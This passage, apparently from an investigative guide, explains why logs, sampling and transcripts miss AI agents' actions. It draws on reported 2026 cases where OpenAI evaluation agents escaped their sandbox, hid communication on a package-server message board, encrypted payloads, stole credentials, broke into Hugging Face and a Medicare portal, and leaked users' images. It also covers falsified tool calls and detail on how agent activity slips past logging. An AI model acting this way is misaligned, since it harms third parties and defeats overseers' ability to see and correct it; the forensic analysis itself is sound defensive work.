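Tail sampling waits until most or all of a trace has arrived before deciding whether to keep it. It can keep every trace that is slow or contains an error, which head sampling can't do because it decides before the outcome is known. This helps find faults, but it does little for an investigator looking for a successful unauthorised read. Suppose an agent uses a borrowed password to open a patient's record. The password is valid, and the server returns the record at normal speed without an error. A sampler that selects for errors and delays would treat this trace like thousands of legitimate ones. OpenTelemetry's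 tail sampler drops any trace that matches none of the operator's rules, as pkg.go.dev's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026) explains. If the operator also keeps a random 1% of ordinary traffic, the trace of the read has a 1% chance of being kept.

The surviving record could even be misleading. If the service marks refused requests as errors, the sampler will keep an agent's failed attempts and discard nearly all its successes. Someone reading the hospital's log might then conclude that its defences had held. An operator can avoid this with a rule that keeps every trace involving patient records, but must set it before the incident.

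The tail sampler waits only 30 seconds by default before deciding whether to keep a trace, but an agent may work for hours. Spans that arrive later follow the original decision only while the sampler still has it stored. After that, unless the operator has configured the sampler to store decisions for longer, it treats the spans as a new trace and decides again, so it may keep the start of a run and lose the end. It also holds only 50,000 traces by default. If more than about 1,700 new traces arrive each second, it discards the oldest before deciding on them. Spans may be lost even earlier, because OpenTelemetry's Go library queues up to 2,048 spans by default and drops any that don't fit, according to pkg.go.dev.

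MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* advises against sampling agents' traces, because a dropped trace may be the only record of a run that nobody can reproduce. MLflow promotes its own agent-tracing product on the same page, but the argument is sound. The advice mostly helps with agent-side records, because a counterparty often can't tell which of its visitors are agents and would have to keep every visitor's traces to be sure of keeping the agents' traces.

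### Why agents strain the formula

The formula for the chance of catching at least one event assumes that the sampler decides about each event independently and with the same probability. Phaal and Panchen list both among the conditions for their statistical model of network packet sampling. An agent's actions don't have to be independent of one another. If an agent opens one file because of what it found in the last, the formula still holds as long as the sampler makes a fresh random choice for each read.

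A sampled log is less likely to record any of a set of events when one sampling decision covers many of them. If the events fall into m groups, and the system keeps or drops each group as a whole, the chance of recording at least one event is 1 − (1 − p)^m, where p is the sampling rate. With 3,000 events and a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, that chance is 0.1% if all the events are in one group, compared with 95% if each event is sampled independently.

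Agents can produce such groups by working in parallel. If a company runs 20 copies of an agent and each has its own trace, sampling at 1% gives an investigator about an 18% chance of finding a record of at least one copy. If one coordinating program starts all 20 under a single trace, the chance falls to 1% for the same work.

Bursts of traffic can lower the sampling rate. Google's first-stage rate depends on the load on the physical machine, and Sachs and Raz report that it can fall from every packet on a quiet host to 1 in 1,000 on a very busy one. An agent that sends ten times as many packets may therefore not leave ten times as many in the sample. Buffers also overflow during bursts, which can remove a long stretch of consecutive records.

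Retries mostly affect the estimate of volume. Agents often repeat a request that timed out or returned something unexpected, and k/p estimates the number of requests, not the number of different files. Suppose a log keeps one request in ten, and an investigator finds 12 reads by an agent. The estimate is 120 requests, but the agent could have read 120 files once each or 40 files three times each. Repeated names among the 12 would be a weak clue, because even if the agent had read every file three times, the investigator should expect only about one matching pair.

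## Logs deleted before anyone looks

Even if a system records an agent's action and keeps the entry after sampling, it usually deletes the entry when a retention period ends. The discovery delay is the time between an action and when someone who could preserve the logs learns of it. The entry survives only if this delay is shorter than the retention period. If a log keeps entries for 30 days and its owner learns of the action after 20, the owner has 10 days left to copy the entry. If the owner learns of it after 40 days, the entry is gone, and extending the retention period will not restore it.

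The owner also has to act on the warning. An organisation that spends two weeks deciding whether it is genuine loses two more weeks of logs, unless somebody saves a copy first.

### Default retention periods

The table gives the default periods in vendors' documentation. To make them easier to compare, the last column applies each one to an entry from June 19, 2026, the date in Australia when an OpenAI agent got into a government health portal. (The portal did not necessarily use any of these products.)

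| Log | What it holds | Default retention | An entry from June 19, 2026 lasts until about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Git events | Clones, fetches and pushes | 7 days | June 26, 2026 |
| Google Cloud, default log bucket | Data Access logs and most others | 30 days | July 19, 2026 |
| AWS CloudTrail Event history | Management events | 90 days | September 17, 2026 |
| GitHub audit log | Administrative events | 180 days | December 16, 2026 |
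| Microsoft Purview Audit (Standard) | Activity in Microsoft 365, including mail reads | 180 days | December 16, 2026 |
| Google Workspace, Google's office suite | Most activity logs | 6 months | December 19, 2026 |
| Microsoft Purview Audit (Premium) | Mail, file and sign-in events | 1 year | June 19, 2027 |
| Google Cloud, required log bucket | Configuration changes | 400 days | July 24, 2027 |

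Google Cloud keeps logs of configuration changes for 400 days, and customers cannot shorten that period. It deletes Data Access logs, which record reads, after 30 days unless the customer chooses a longer period. If the client in the storage example had used Google Cloud and switched on Data Access logs, it would still have had records of the 40 reads when it found its text on the website after three weeks. If it had found the text after five weeks, it would have had only the record of the changed setting, and its log would have looked the same as that of a client who had never logged reads.

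On AWS, by contrast, logged reads may outlast the default record of changes. That default record is CloudTrail's Event history, and the 90-day limit applies only to it. Logged reads go to the customer's own storage, where they stay until the customer, or a rule the customer sets, deletes them.

Microsoft kept Audit (Standard) log entries for 90 days until October 2023, when it doubled the period to 180 days. The one-year period in Audit (Premium) depends on each user's licence, so a company can have a year of records for one employee's mailbox and six months for another's.

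GitHub's seven-day retention period is the hardest to work with. If an agent clones a private repository and the owner notices ten days later, GitHub's log no longer has a record of the clone, although the owner would have a copy if they had been streaming the log. Some services that agents use, such as disposable mailboxes, keep messages for even less time.

### Logs with a size limit

Many servers limit a log by size instead of age. When the current file is full, the software starts a new one, and when it has a set number of files it deletes the oldest. Administrators call this rotation. The retention period then depends on how busy the system is:

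retention period = capacity of the log ÷ rate of writing

Kubernetes, for example, stores the output of each program it runs in up to five files of about 10 megabytes each by default. If a web service writes 200 bytes for each request (a figure chosen for illustration), the files hold about 262,000 requests. That covers three days of traffic at one request a second, but only about three and a half hours if an agent adds 20 requests a second.

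The extra traffic causes every entry in the log to be deleted sooner, including the agent's own. If an agent opened a sensitive file at 9 a.m. and then sent 20 requests a second, the record of that read would be gone by about 12:30 p.m. A badly written search that kept retrying could do this without any intent to hide the read. Kubernetes' usual command for viewing these logs also shows only the newest file, which would cover about 40 minutes at that rate.

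Agent traffic heavy enough to strain a service would also fill a size-limited log quickly. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, says that requests from agents it believes OpenAI operated may have contributed to a partial outage in May, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). That account does not mention any loss of logs.

The date of the oldest surviving entry shows how far back a log of this kind goes, which no settings page can show. An investigator should note that date before more traffic arrives.

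### The Medicare portal

The discovery delay in the Australian case was just under 83 days, measured from the access to the portal to OpenAI's email to Services Australia. The portal publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which bases its timeline on almost 100 pages of correspondence tabled in the Australian parliament, places the access at around 4 to 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian Eastern time. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, also Australian time. The usual count of 84 days, given in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, mixes two time zones, because it was still June 18 in the United States when the access took place.

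OpenAI had known for at least 29 of those days. It said publicly that a review had identified the activity in mid-August, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). According to the timeline from the tabled correspondence, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by August 12.

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw it at 2:12 p.m. on September 11. For the purpose of saving logs, the discovery delay ended then, a little over 84 days after the access. The popular figure is close to this, but it refers to a different interval.

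Services Australia began checking the claim on Monday, September 14. It confirmed the vulnerability on September 15 and notified the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber-security and signals intelligence agency, the same day. On September 22, it first contacted OpenAI for details, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

If logs were kept for 90 days, the relevant entries would have been deleted on September 17, two days after the agency confirmed the flaw and five days before it asked OpenAI for details. To keep them, somebody would have had to copy the logs within six days of seeing the email, and for most of that time the agency did not know whether the warning was real. Katy Gallagher, the minister for the public service, said that the inbox was prone to hoaxes. If logs were kept for only 30 days, all entries of the agent's activity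 would have been gone by July 19, before OpenAI had connected its agents to Hugging Face.

The agency had good reason to want its own logs, because OpenAI's account of the incident changed. The September 10 email said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and it described one small test file that the model wrote to the server. OpenAI's later statement said the model had retrieved internal files and credentials and had written more than one file. OpenAI may have learned more as its review went on. But a victim without surviving logs could not have corrected the first account, and would have had to take the second on trust too.

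Nothing on the Australian side raised an alarm in June. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised the investigation would also examine why government systems failed to detect the breach. When the other party does not notice an action, how soon it finds out depends entirely on how quickly the operator discovers the action and reports it.

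### Bushfire data in New South Wales

The delay was longer in a second Australian case. In June, OpenAI's agents accessed a New South Wales government website and historical, non-public data on bushfires. OpenAI discovered the access on September 29 and told the state government and the Signals Directorate after a 48-hour review, according to Guardian reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny.

Public accounts say only that the access took place in June. OpenAI found it between 91 days later, if it happened on June 30, and 120 days later, if it happened on June 1. If the log entries were kept for 90 days, they would have been deleted before OpenAI knew of the access, and the state government could not have saved them however quickly it responded. If they were kept for 180 days, they would still have been available for at least 60 more days.

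Hugging Face, by contrast, found the intrusion itself. The break-in happened in July and the company disclosed it on July 16, so it must have discovered it within about two weeks at most. A log kept for the default 30 days would still have covered the break-in.

### OpenAI's review of its own records

Much of the delay in the Medicare case occurred because nobody was looking. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its agents on July 20, a month after the Medicare access, and only then began to search earlier training and evaluation runs for other victims. It took up to 23 days to find the Medicare activity and another 29 to report it. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it was waiting to finish its investigation so that it could report in full. OpenAI concedes that it should have shared its early findings. An early warning with only the name of the system and the date would have been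 enough to save logs.

The Guardian attributes the later discovery of the New South Wales access to the volume of data. OpenAI posts updates on the search on a page titled *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. An update of September 30, which Zahn quotes in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, gave the size of the records as about 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes. OpenAI is searching them with about 7,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, or over $15 million for 30 days.

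The review starts with a broad search. Three passes by AI models then narrow the results, and human investigators look at the remaining cases. OpenAI is looking for cases in which models accessed and changed websites, or took actions involving passwords, access keys and other credentials. Plain reads of unprotected pages would presumably not stand out. That makes sense if the aim is to find harm, but it means the review will not produce a full list of what the agents accessed or changed.

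OpenAI had notified dozens of outside parties by September 25, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. OpenAI put the number at over 100 organisations as of September 26. It says a notice does not mean that private information was accessed or a system compromised, and that it prefers to notify when in doubt.

One month into the search, OpenAI had found no other compromise on the scale of Hugging Face, but it expected more cases, some of them months old. The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* notes that the company had earlier said the work would take months. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face intrusion as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The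 attorney general's figure counts incidents and OpenAI's figure of more than 100 counts organisations, so neither shows whether the review is nearly done.

The order of the search matters to the victims. OpenAI says that it is working back through its records month by month. If it starts with the newest, it will reach the oldest actions last, when the counterparties' logs are most likely to have gone. Suppose a review needs s days to get through each day's worth of records. It then reaches an action that was t days old at the start after another s × t days, so the discovery delay is:

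t + s × t = t × (1 + s)

If the review covers one day of records per day (s = 1), an action that was 45 days old when the search began will be 90 days old when it is found, just as a 90-day log deletes it. Doubling the speed (s = 0.5) would extend that limit to actions that were 60 days old. OpenAI has not published a figure for s, and its search is not strictly in date order, since it found the two June accesses in Australia about seven weeks apart. Even so, one reason to spend heavily on processors is that finding an action a day sooner leaves another day to check other parties' logs before they are deleted.

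OpenAI could carry out the review only because it had kept the records. If it had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it could not have found the June access in August, and Services Australia, which had not noticed the access, might never have learned of it.

Organisations that were not the target, such as a hosting company or a relay service, may not hear of an incident even though they could hold useful log entries. OpenAI notifies affected organisations privately and generally withholds their names when that is needed to protect them. Its published reports of misaligned behaviour put cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible". This caution has a good security reason, since an early announcement could point attackers to an open flaw, but logs held by other organisations continue to expire in the meantime.

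### How much of a long campaign survives

The Medicare access took about an hour, so its log entries would have been either all kept or all deleted. When an agent works in a system for months, the older entries are deleted while the newer ones remain.

Suppose the agent's activity lasts L days and ends D days before somebody preserves the logs. On that day the newest entry is D days old and the oldest is D + L days old. A log with a retention period of R days holds everything younger than R. If the agent spread its actions evenly over the campaign, the share still in the log is:

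(R − D) / L

The result is limited to the range 0 to 1. If R is less than D, even the newest entry has been deleted, and if R is greater than D + L, every entry remains.

A campaign from March 6 to September 20 has a length L of 198 days. If the owner preserves the logs on September 28, the delay D is 8 days. With 30 days' retention, the preserved logs cover (30 − 8)/198 of the campaign, or about 11%. With 90 days' retention they cover about 41%, and with 180 days' about 87%. While the logs cover only part of the campaign, each further day of delay removes about half a percentage point of coverage.

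An agent is active when somebody runs it, so its actions are unlikely to be spread so evenly over time. The table compares the even case with two others where 80% of the actions fall in a single week and the rest are spread evenly over the remaining 191 days.

| Retention | Even activity | 80% in the first week | 80% in the last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 days | 11% | 2% | 82% |
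| 90 days | 41% | 9% | 88% |
| 180 days | 87% | 18% | 97% |
| 400 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 180 days' retention, the formula gives 87%, but the true figure could be 18%. An investigator who has only the log cannot tell which column applies, because the entries that would show a busy first week have been deleted.

A count of entries also gives every action equal weight. The first days of a campaign often matter most to an investigation, because they show how the agent got in and where it found the credentials it used later. The 180-day log here has lost its first 26 days, so it may contain thousands of requests that used a valid password but no record of how the agent obtained it.

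The owner may not know how long the campaign lasted. A 90-day log preserved on September 28 goes back only to June 30. If the agent first appears in the log on June 30, it was probably active before then. If it first appears on August 20, the seven weeks without it are reasonable evidence that it started around that date, although it could have been active in the spring and then paused.

Logs kept for different lengths of time can also make events appear in the wrong order. On Google Cloud's defaults, with Data Access logging switched on, the owner in this example would have the configuration changes from all 198 days but the reads only from August 29 onwards. An investigator combining them could easily conclude that the agent had spent nearly six months changing settings before it started to open files. Writing down the earliest date each log could cover before building a timeline helps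 avoid this mistake.

### Rebuilding entries from other data

A company that has lost log entries can sometimes reconstruct them from other data it holds. OpenAI had to do this with part of its own audit log, which covered events such as adding a user or deleting a project. According to a write-up on its status page, the company could not restore the field that identified who had acted. That field had held the API key or session, the network address and details of the user's software, and OpenAI had not stored this information elsewhere. For some kinds of event, it could reconstruct only the latest update to each item, because it had no detailed history of earlier ones.

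The client in the storage example would face the same limits if its log had expired. The bucket's current settings would not show which account had given the second account access, or whether the agent had opened the bucket to anyone else and then closed it again. The client would also have nothing from which to reconstruct the 40 reads.

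## Actions on the machine where the agent runs

The agent wrote the summary on the consultant's laptop without using anyone else's system, so no outside record was created, and longer log retention would not have helped. Agents do much of their work this way. They read and edit local files, collect passwords, start other programs, combine data in memory and leave messages for other agents on the same machine. Evidence of these actions has to come from the machine, the transcript or the company that runs the model.

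### What the operating system keeps

An operating system such as Linux or Windows handles every request to open a file or start a program, so it could log them all, but by default it logs very few.

Linux stores the time at which a program last read each file. To save work, it normally updates this time only if the file has changed since the last recorded read, or if the recorded time is at least 24 hours old. If a backup program's read of a password file is recorded at 2 a.m. and an agent reads the unchanged file at 10 a.m., the recorded time stays at 2 a.m. Even when Linux records the agent's read, the timestamp doesn't identify the reader, and a later read by any other program can replace it. Windows stopped updating access times by default in Vista, and in recent versions the default depends partly on the size of the system disk.

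As in the cloud, changes leave more evidence than reads. Both systems store the time of a file's last change, and Windows also keeps a journal of files that programs create, change or delete. The journal doesn't record who made a change or what the file contained before, and Windows overwrites the oldest entries.

To log reads, an administrator has to choose the files in advance. On Linux, an audit rule can record each time a program opens a chosen file, along with the program and the user's account. Windows produces no entries unless the administrator both turns on auditing of file access and marks the files or folders to audit. As with a new trail in AWS, turning on auditing in either system doesn't recover earlier reads.

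An agent on a laptop usually runs under its user's account, so the audit log may list the user's name whether the user or the agent opened a file. The program's name may not show who opened it either, because agents often use the same command-line tools as people. An investigator needs a log of program starts to trace the tool back to the program that started it, and from there to the agent's software.

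Neither Linux nor Windows keeps a full log of program starts by default. Linux lists the programs that are running, but a program drops off the list when it finishes. Windows can log each program start, but an administrator has to switch this on, and a separate option adds the full command. Desktop versions of Windows keep some data about recently used programs to make them load faster, and this data can show that a program ran and when. The saved history of typed commands normally covers only interactive sessions, in which a person types at a prompt, so it usually misses the commands an agent's software runs.

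Reads of environment variables are even harder to record. These variables are named values, often including passwords and access keys, that a program receives when it starts. The program holds them in its own memory and can look one up without asking the operating system, so no audit rule can catch the lookup. If an agent runs a separate command to list all the variables, a log of program starts could show the command but not the values it printed.

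Combining data in memory is just as hard to see. Suppose an agent at a hospital opens a list of patients and a list of staff and works out which nurses have been patients. An audit log could show that the agent opened both files, but the new list, which may be more sensitive than either, exists only in memory until the agent saves or sends it. Until then, an investigator could recover it only by copying the memory while the program was still running.

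Agents on one machine can exchange messages through a shared file or a local connection. Traffic on a local connection never leaves the machine, so a network log such as AWS's flow log can't include it.

| Action | Default trace | What an administrator can switch on | What can survive deletion of a container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | At most one access time, with no reader's name | Audit rules on Linux; file auditing on Windows | The host's audit records |
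| Changing a file | The new contents and the time of the last change | The same, plus backups to keep the old contents | Backups and files stored outside the container |
| Looking up an environment variable | None | Nothing for the lookup itself | Nothing |
| Starting a program | Little on Linux; some traces on desktop Windows | Logging of program starts | The host's or a sensor's records |
| Combining data in memory | None | Memory capture while the program runs | An earlier memory capture |
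| Messages between agents on one machine | Any files the agents leave behind | Audit rules for connections; message logging in the agents' software | Messages stored outside the container |

Companies can also install endpoint sensors, security programs that report activity on laptops and servers to a central system. These sensors typically record program starts, network connections and file changes, but omit most file reads because there are so many. The reports can outlast the machine, but someone still has to interpret them.

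On June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something inside its research environment was probing many machines for open services. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders linked the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were using the package server as a message board and a route to other machines. On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI took the server offline on July 5, after the agents' activity had made it unavailable, and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. The next day, agents reached the public internet. OpenAI had a record of the local activity, and had interpreted it at least partly correctly, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

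### When an operator deletes a container

Operators often run agents in containers, isolated environments with their own files and programs, and delete each container when its task ends. Docker, a widely used container system, stores a container's file changes in a separate layer and deletes that layer with the container. By default, it also deletes the log of what the container's main program printed. If the operator stops the container without deleting it, its programs end and the contents of memory are lost, but the files remain.

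Files survive the deletion of a container if the operator has stored them outside it. Audit records can survive too, because containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, and an audit rule on the host can cover programs inside them. If the operator gives each agent a virtual machine instead, each machine has its own kernel, and the local logs disappear with the machine unless they have been copied elsewhere.

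OpenAI's research environment gave each run its own container. On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its container, and a second agent did the same later that night. These were serious steps towards the attack on Hugging Face, which could not have logged them because they took place entirely on OpenAI's machines. An agent with that much control may also be able to alter the host's audit records, which is a reason to keep logs outside the agent's control.

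In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes a passage from Hugging Face's timeline that describes thousands of small decisions made across "short-lived sandbox environments". A sandbox is any environment meant to confine a program. When an operator deletes one, any evidence that existed only there is lost.

### Transcripts left on disk

Coding agents that run on a user's machine usually save their transcripts there. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stores them in the user's home directory. As of 2025, it deleted a transcript by default once the session had been inactive for 30 days, and users could change the period. Vendors change such defaults, so an investigator should check the version and settings on the machine. The investigator should also copy the transcripts before restarting the agent, in case that triggers a clean-up.

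An investigator can learn more from these files than from any counterparty's log. OALABS, a group of security researchers, obtained more than 1,000 sessions in which an attacker had used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to break into companies. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the attacker had copied the agents onto somebody else's server. The server's owner discovered the intrusion, downloaded the attacker's entire working directory, and shared it with OALABS. If the attacker had used a server under his own control, OALABS would probably not have obtained the sessions.

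The sessions included the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used, the models' reasoning and the requests the models refused under their usage policies. They documented breaches of at least 14 companies. Without the sessions, each company would have had only its own logs, which might have shown connections from the hijacked server and cast suspicion on the server's owner. The sessions pointed instead to a man who had asked Claude to help edit a résumé containing his full name, and who later confirmed his home network address while investigating a suspected break-in on one of his own machines. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

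The agents had suggested ways to make money, including extortion and selling access, but nothing in the sessions confirmed that he had made any. He could have sold the data from another computer without using an agent, so we can infer little from this lack of evidence.

Claude also drafted a report on each target it breached, describing how it had gained access and putting a dollar value on the data. A model's account of its own actions can be mistaken or exaggerated, so an investigator should check each report against the tool results in the same session before relying on it as a record of the crimes.

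A transcript also omits some of what happened on the machine, because it records only what passed between the model and its tools. If an agent writes a short program that searches 1,000 files and prints one line, the transcript contains the program and the line but not the contents of the files. An investigator would need to run the program again on the same files to find out what it read, and the files may have changed since. Many agents also shorten long tool results before passing them to the model, and the saved transcript may contain only the shortened version.

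A separate log of program starts can expose falsified tool calls like those METR found, as long as the agent cannot alter that log too.

### The model provider's copy

Most agents on laptops use a model that a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs remotely. The agent's software sends the prompt and each tool result to the provider, which sends back the model's answer. So when the agent passes any part of a local file to the model, the provider receives a copy of that part.

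A case from NordLayer, a network-security company, shows how much can reach a provider this way. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports that a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for an access token to GitLab, a service that hosts code. The file also contained production passwords, a token for the company's human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the entire file in 10 sessions over three weeks, each time sending its contents to an external AI service.

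GitLab could have logged the assistant's use of its own token. The human resources system had nothing to log, because the assistant read that system's token from a local file without contacting the system. The file's access time could have recorded at most one of the 10 reads. When the assistant later opened a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more credentials. It then acknowledged that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

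NordLayer noticed the reads with AI Scout, a monitoring product, so the case is also an advertisement. TechRadar does not name the company or the AI service, and one case can't show how common the problem is. Still, the mechanism is ordinary, since an engineer had given the assistant a legitimate reason to open the file and the assistant read more than it needed.

NordLayer described a second case in which an employee's assistant could not reach some pages in the company's documentation system through its official connection. The employee asked whether a separate token would work, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The documentation system may have logged the page reads under the employee's credentials, but only a copy of the conversation could show that the official connection had failed and that the employee had then suggested the token.

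An agent that controls the laptop can edit a transcript on disk but not a provider's copy. The provider's copy may contain the same tool result many times, because models don't remember earlier requests by themselves and an agent's software often resends the conversation with every new one. A password that the agent read once can then appear in dozens of requests.

How long the provider keeps the copy depends on the product and the contract. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept API customers' prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Approved customers could have zero retention, which meant OpenAI did not store this content after answering the request. Such arrangements suit companies with sensitive data, but if one of their agents causes harm, the provider may have nothing to hand over. An investigator should still ask, because these contracts can have exceptions, for example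 when the law requires a provider to keep data.

Providers may keep rule-breaking conversations longer, but this would have preserved little of the OALABS case. Across more than 1,000 sessions, Claude raised nine policy violations and Codex one. Even if each violation occurred in a different session and the providers kept all 10, they would have kept less than 1% of the sessions.

Attribution can also fail at the provider. The attacker used a copy of Claude stolen from a software developer and had other stolen copies in his directory. If those copies still used their owners' accounts, Anthropic's records would have linked the attacks to the owners.

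Like the transcript, the provider's copy omits whatever a program on the laptop read but did not pass to the model. If the model runs on the laptop, as many openly released models can, no provider receives anything.

### Agents on an employee's desktop

AI vendors often give their business customers an audit log. These logs mostly cover events on the vendor's servers, such as sign-ins, settings changes and stored conversations. When a desktop agent opens a file on an employee's computer, the vendor's log includes this only if the application reports it.

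Anthropic released Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, in January 2026. In the first months, Anthropic told business customers that its audit logs, interface for compliance tools and data exports did not cover Cowork activity. Cowork kept conversation histories on the employee's computer. A company that had paid for an audit log and switched it on could therefore still have had no central record of the files Cowork had opened.

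Anthropic then added a way for administrators to send Cowork's activity to their own monitoring systems. This is separate from the audit log and helps only companies that set it up. Anthropic may have extended the audit log since then, so a company should confirm what the log currently covers before relying on it. For an incident early in 2026, investigators should look first at the employee's computer and copy its transcripts before the company wipes or reissues the machine.

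### The 17,600 recovered actions

The Hugging Face intrusion left agent-side records in two places, OpenAI's systems and an outside code sandbox that the agents had used as a staging post. Hugging Face had no access to OpenAI's transcripts when it began investigating, but it recovered the sandbox logs. In the timeline Schneier quotes, Hugging Face counts about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13.

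Hugging Face took the agents' actions from the sandbox logs and could map them to commands and to answers submitted for the evaluation. It then matched actions with its own platform logs, mainly those from its API and the machines that process datasets. The timeline covers about four and a half days, but Hugging Face says the agents spent only about two and a half days inside its infrastructure. Its own logs could have shown little of the other two days, when the agents were moving through other parties' systems.

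The sandbox logs also preserved many failures. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face said that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the technical account, said that every destructive request the agent made to the cloud provider used a mode that only simulates the action. Failed and simulated actions do not change the target, so an investigator who examined only the state of Hugging Face's systems afterwards would have missed them.

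| Source | What it supplied | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Logs from the outside sandbox | Commands and evaluation submissions | Work inside OpenAI's containers |
| Hugging Face's platform logs | Matching events on its own systems | Most activity before the agents arrived, and their reasoning |
| OpenAI's transcripts | Reasoning, tool calls and results | Exact times, and periods lost to resets or early cut-offs |
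| Copy of the agents' message board | More than 70,000 messages and files | Messages sent by other routes |

Hugging Face describes the 17,600 as the actions it could recover, and nobody has published a total. METR counted roughly 700 agents in the attack, which would average about 25 recovered actions per agent. Most of the transcripts METR reviewed were very long, often many millions of tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes), so Hugging Face's count probably leaves out much of the agents' work. Some of that work, though, would have been reasoning or messages rather than actions against Hugging Face.

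Some of what Hugging Face recovered was also unreadable at first because the agents had split and encrypted many of their payloads (the code and data they sent). Hugging Face deciphered most of these payloads using openly released AI models, but the contents of the rest are unknown.

In its first notice, on July 16, Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data. The technical account followed on July 27, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI's August report added that agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and gained full control of "at least one" production node.

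OpenAI's transcripts showed the agents' reasoning, but METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation whose staff member worked with METR on the investigation, found that these had limits too. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation. The investigators' largest set contained 1,196 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for the name of the main message board. An agent that took part in the attack without using the board could be missing from that set. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, may have caught some of these agents.

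METR estimated that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board, but the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of that activity. The figures differ because some transcripts had lost activity when containers reset, and an unknown fraction appeared to stop early.

Each message left a copy on the board, outside the agent's container, but the board had no record of the files an agent read inside its container. If the resets removed activity at random, the transcripts might also be missing just under 10% of local actions. But an agent might have been doing something unusual when its container reset, and METR's test could not detect that. The 90% figure therefore applies only to messages, and nobody has a comparable figure for local actions.

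METR also received only part of the message board. OpenAI estimated that this part held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the package server. METR found the estimate consistent with its own understanding but did not check it carefully. The agents also passed files to one another through outside services, though METR's searches suggested that these services carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

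The agents may have been able to alter the board too. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights on the cluster of machines that ran it, and OpenAI did not copy it until July 20. METR thought significant changes were unlikely because the agents had little reason to make them, and every attempt it had seen to delete messages had failed. But METR had no transcripts from the later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, so it could not check what the agents had done with their administrator rights.

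OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct exact times for every action with the time and computing power available. METR had too much text to read without help, so it used AI agents to analyse the transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. A recorded action can therefore still be missing from the investigators' account.

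### The 53 leaked images

In another case, OpenAI knew what its agents had done but not whom they had harmed. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed on its page about misaligned models that agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites. The company had identified "53 instances to date", according to its statement as quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026). The links were not publicly listed, and the hosting companies had helped to remove most of the content. Press reports give the figure as 53 images. The count is provisional, as "to date" indicates, and OpenAI is still searching its records.

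OpenAI said it could not notify the users because "our technical approach and privacy policy" prevented it from "reassociating" the images with the people who had supplied them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, explains that the images came from accounts whose settings let OpenAI train models on their data. Before training, OpenAI removes account details, then uses a filter to strip out names, contact details and account numbers. The agents therefore received images that OpenAI had already separated from their owners.

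A perfect transcript could show which image an agent posted, where and when, but it could not identify an account that was missing from the data the agent received. The image host's log could not identify the account either, because it would record the agent as the uploader. Someone might recognise their own picture, but that is unlikely when the link was never public and the host has since removed the image.

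OpenAI's explanation combines a technical obstacle with a policy one, and an investigator should separate them. If OpenAI has destroyed every link between the images and the accounts, no request can recover those links. If it still holds the original uploads with their account details, it might be able to match them by comparing the images, and its privacy policy would be the main barrier. OpenAI has not said publicly which is the case. It also declined to say how it had determined that the images came from users, and Constantin notes that it would not say whether they showed real people or when the agents had posted them.

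OpenAI had good reason to remove the account details, because the agents might otherwise have posted names along with the pictures. A company could instead keep a separate, restricted list that links each training image to an account. That would let the company notify users after a leak, but anyone who obtained the list could undo much of the anonymisation.

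## Relay services and services that keep no logs

When an agent acts beyond its own machine, another party can log the activity, but that party may be dealing with a relay service rather than with the agent directly. Agents often work through these services, most of which are ordinary web tools. For example, a translation site fetches the page it translates, a web archive fetches the page it saves, and a security scanner opens a suspicious link so that its user doesn't have to.

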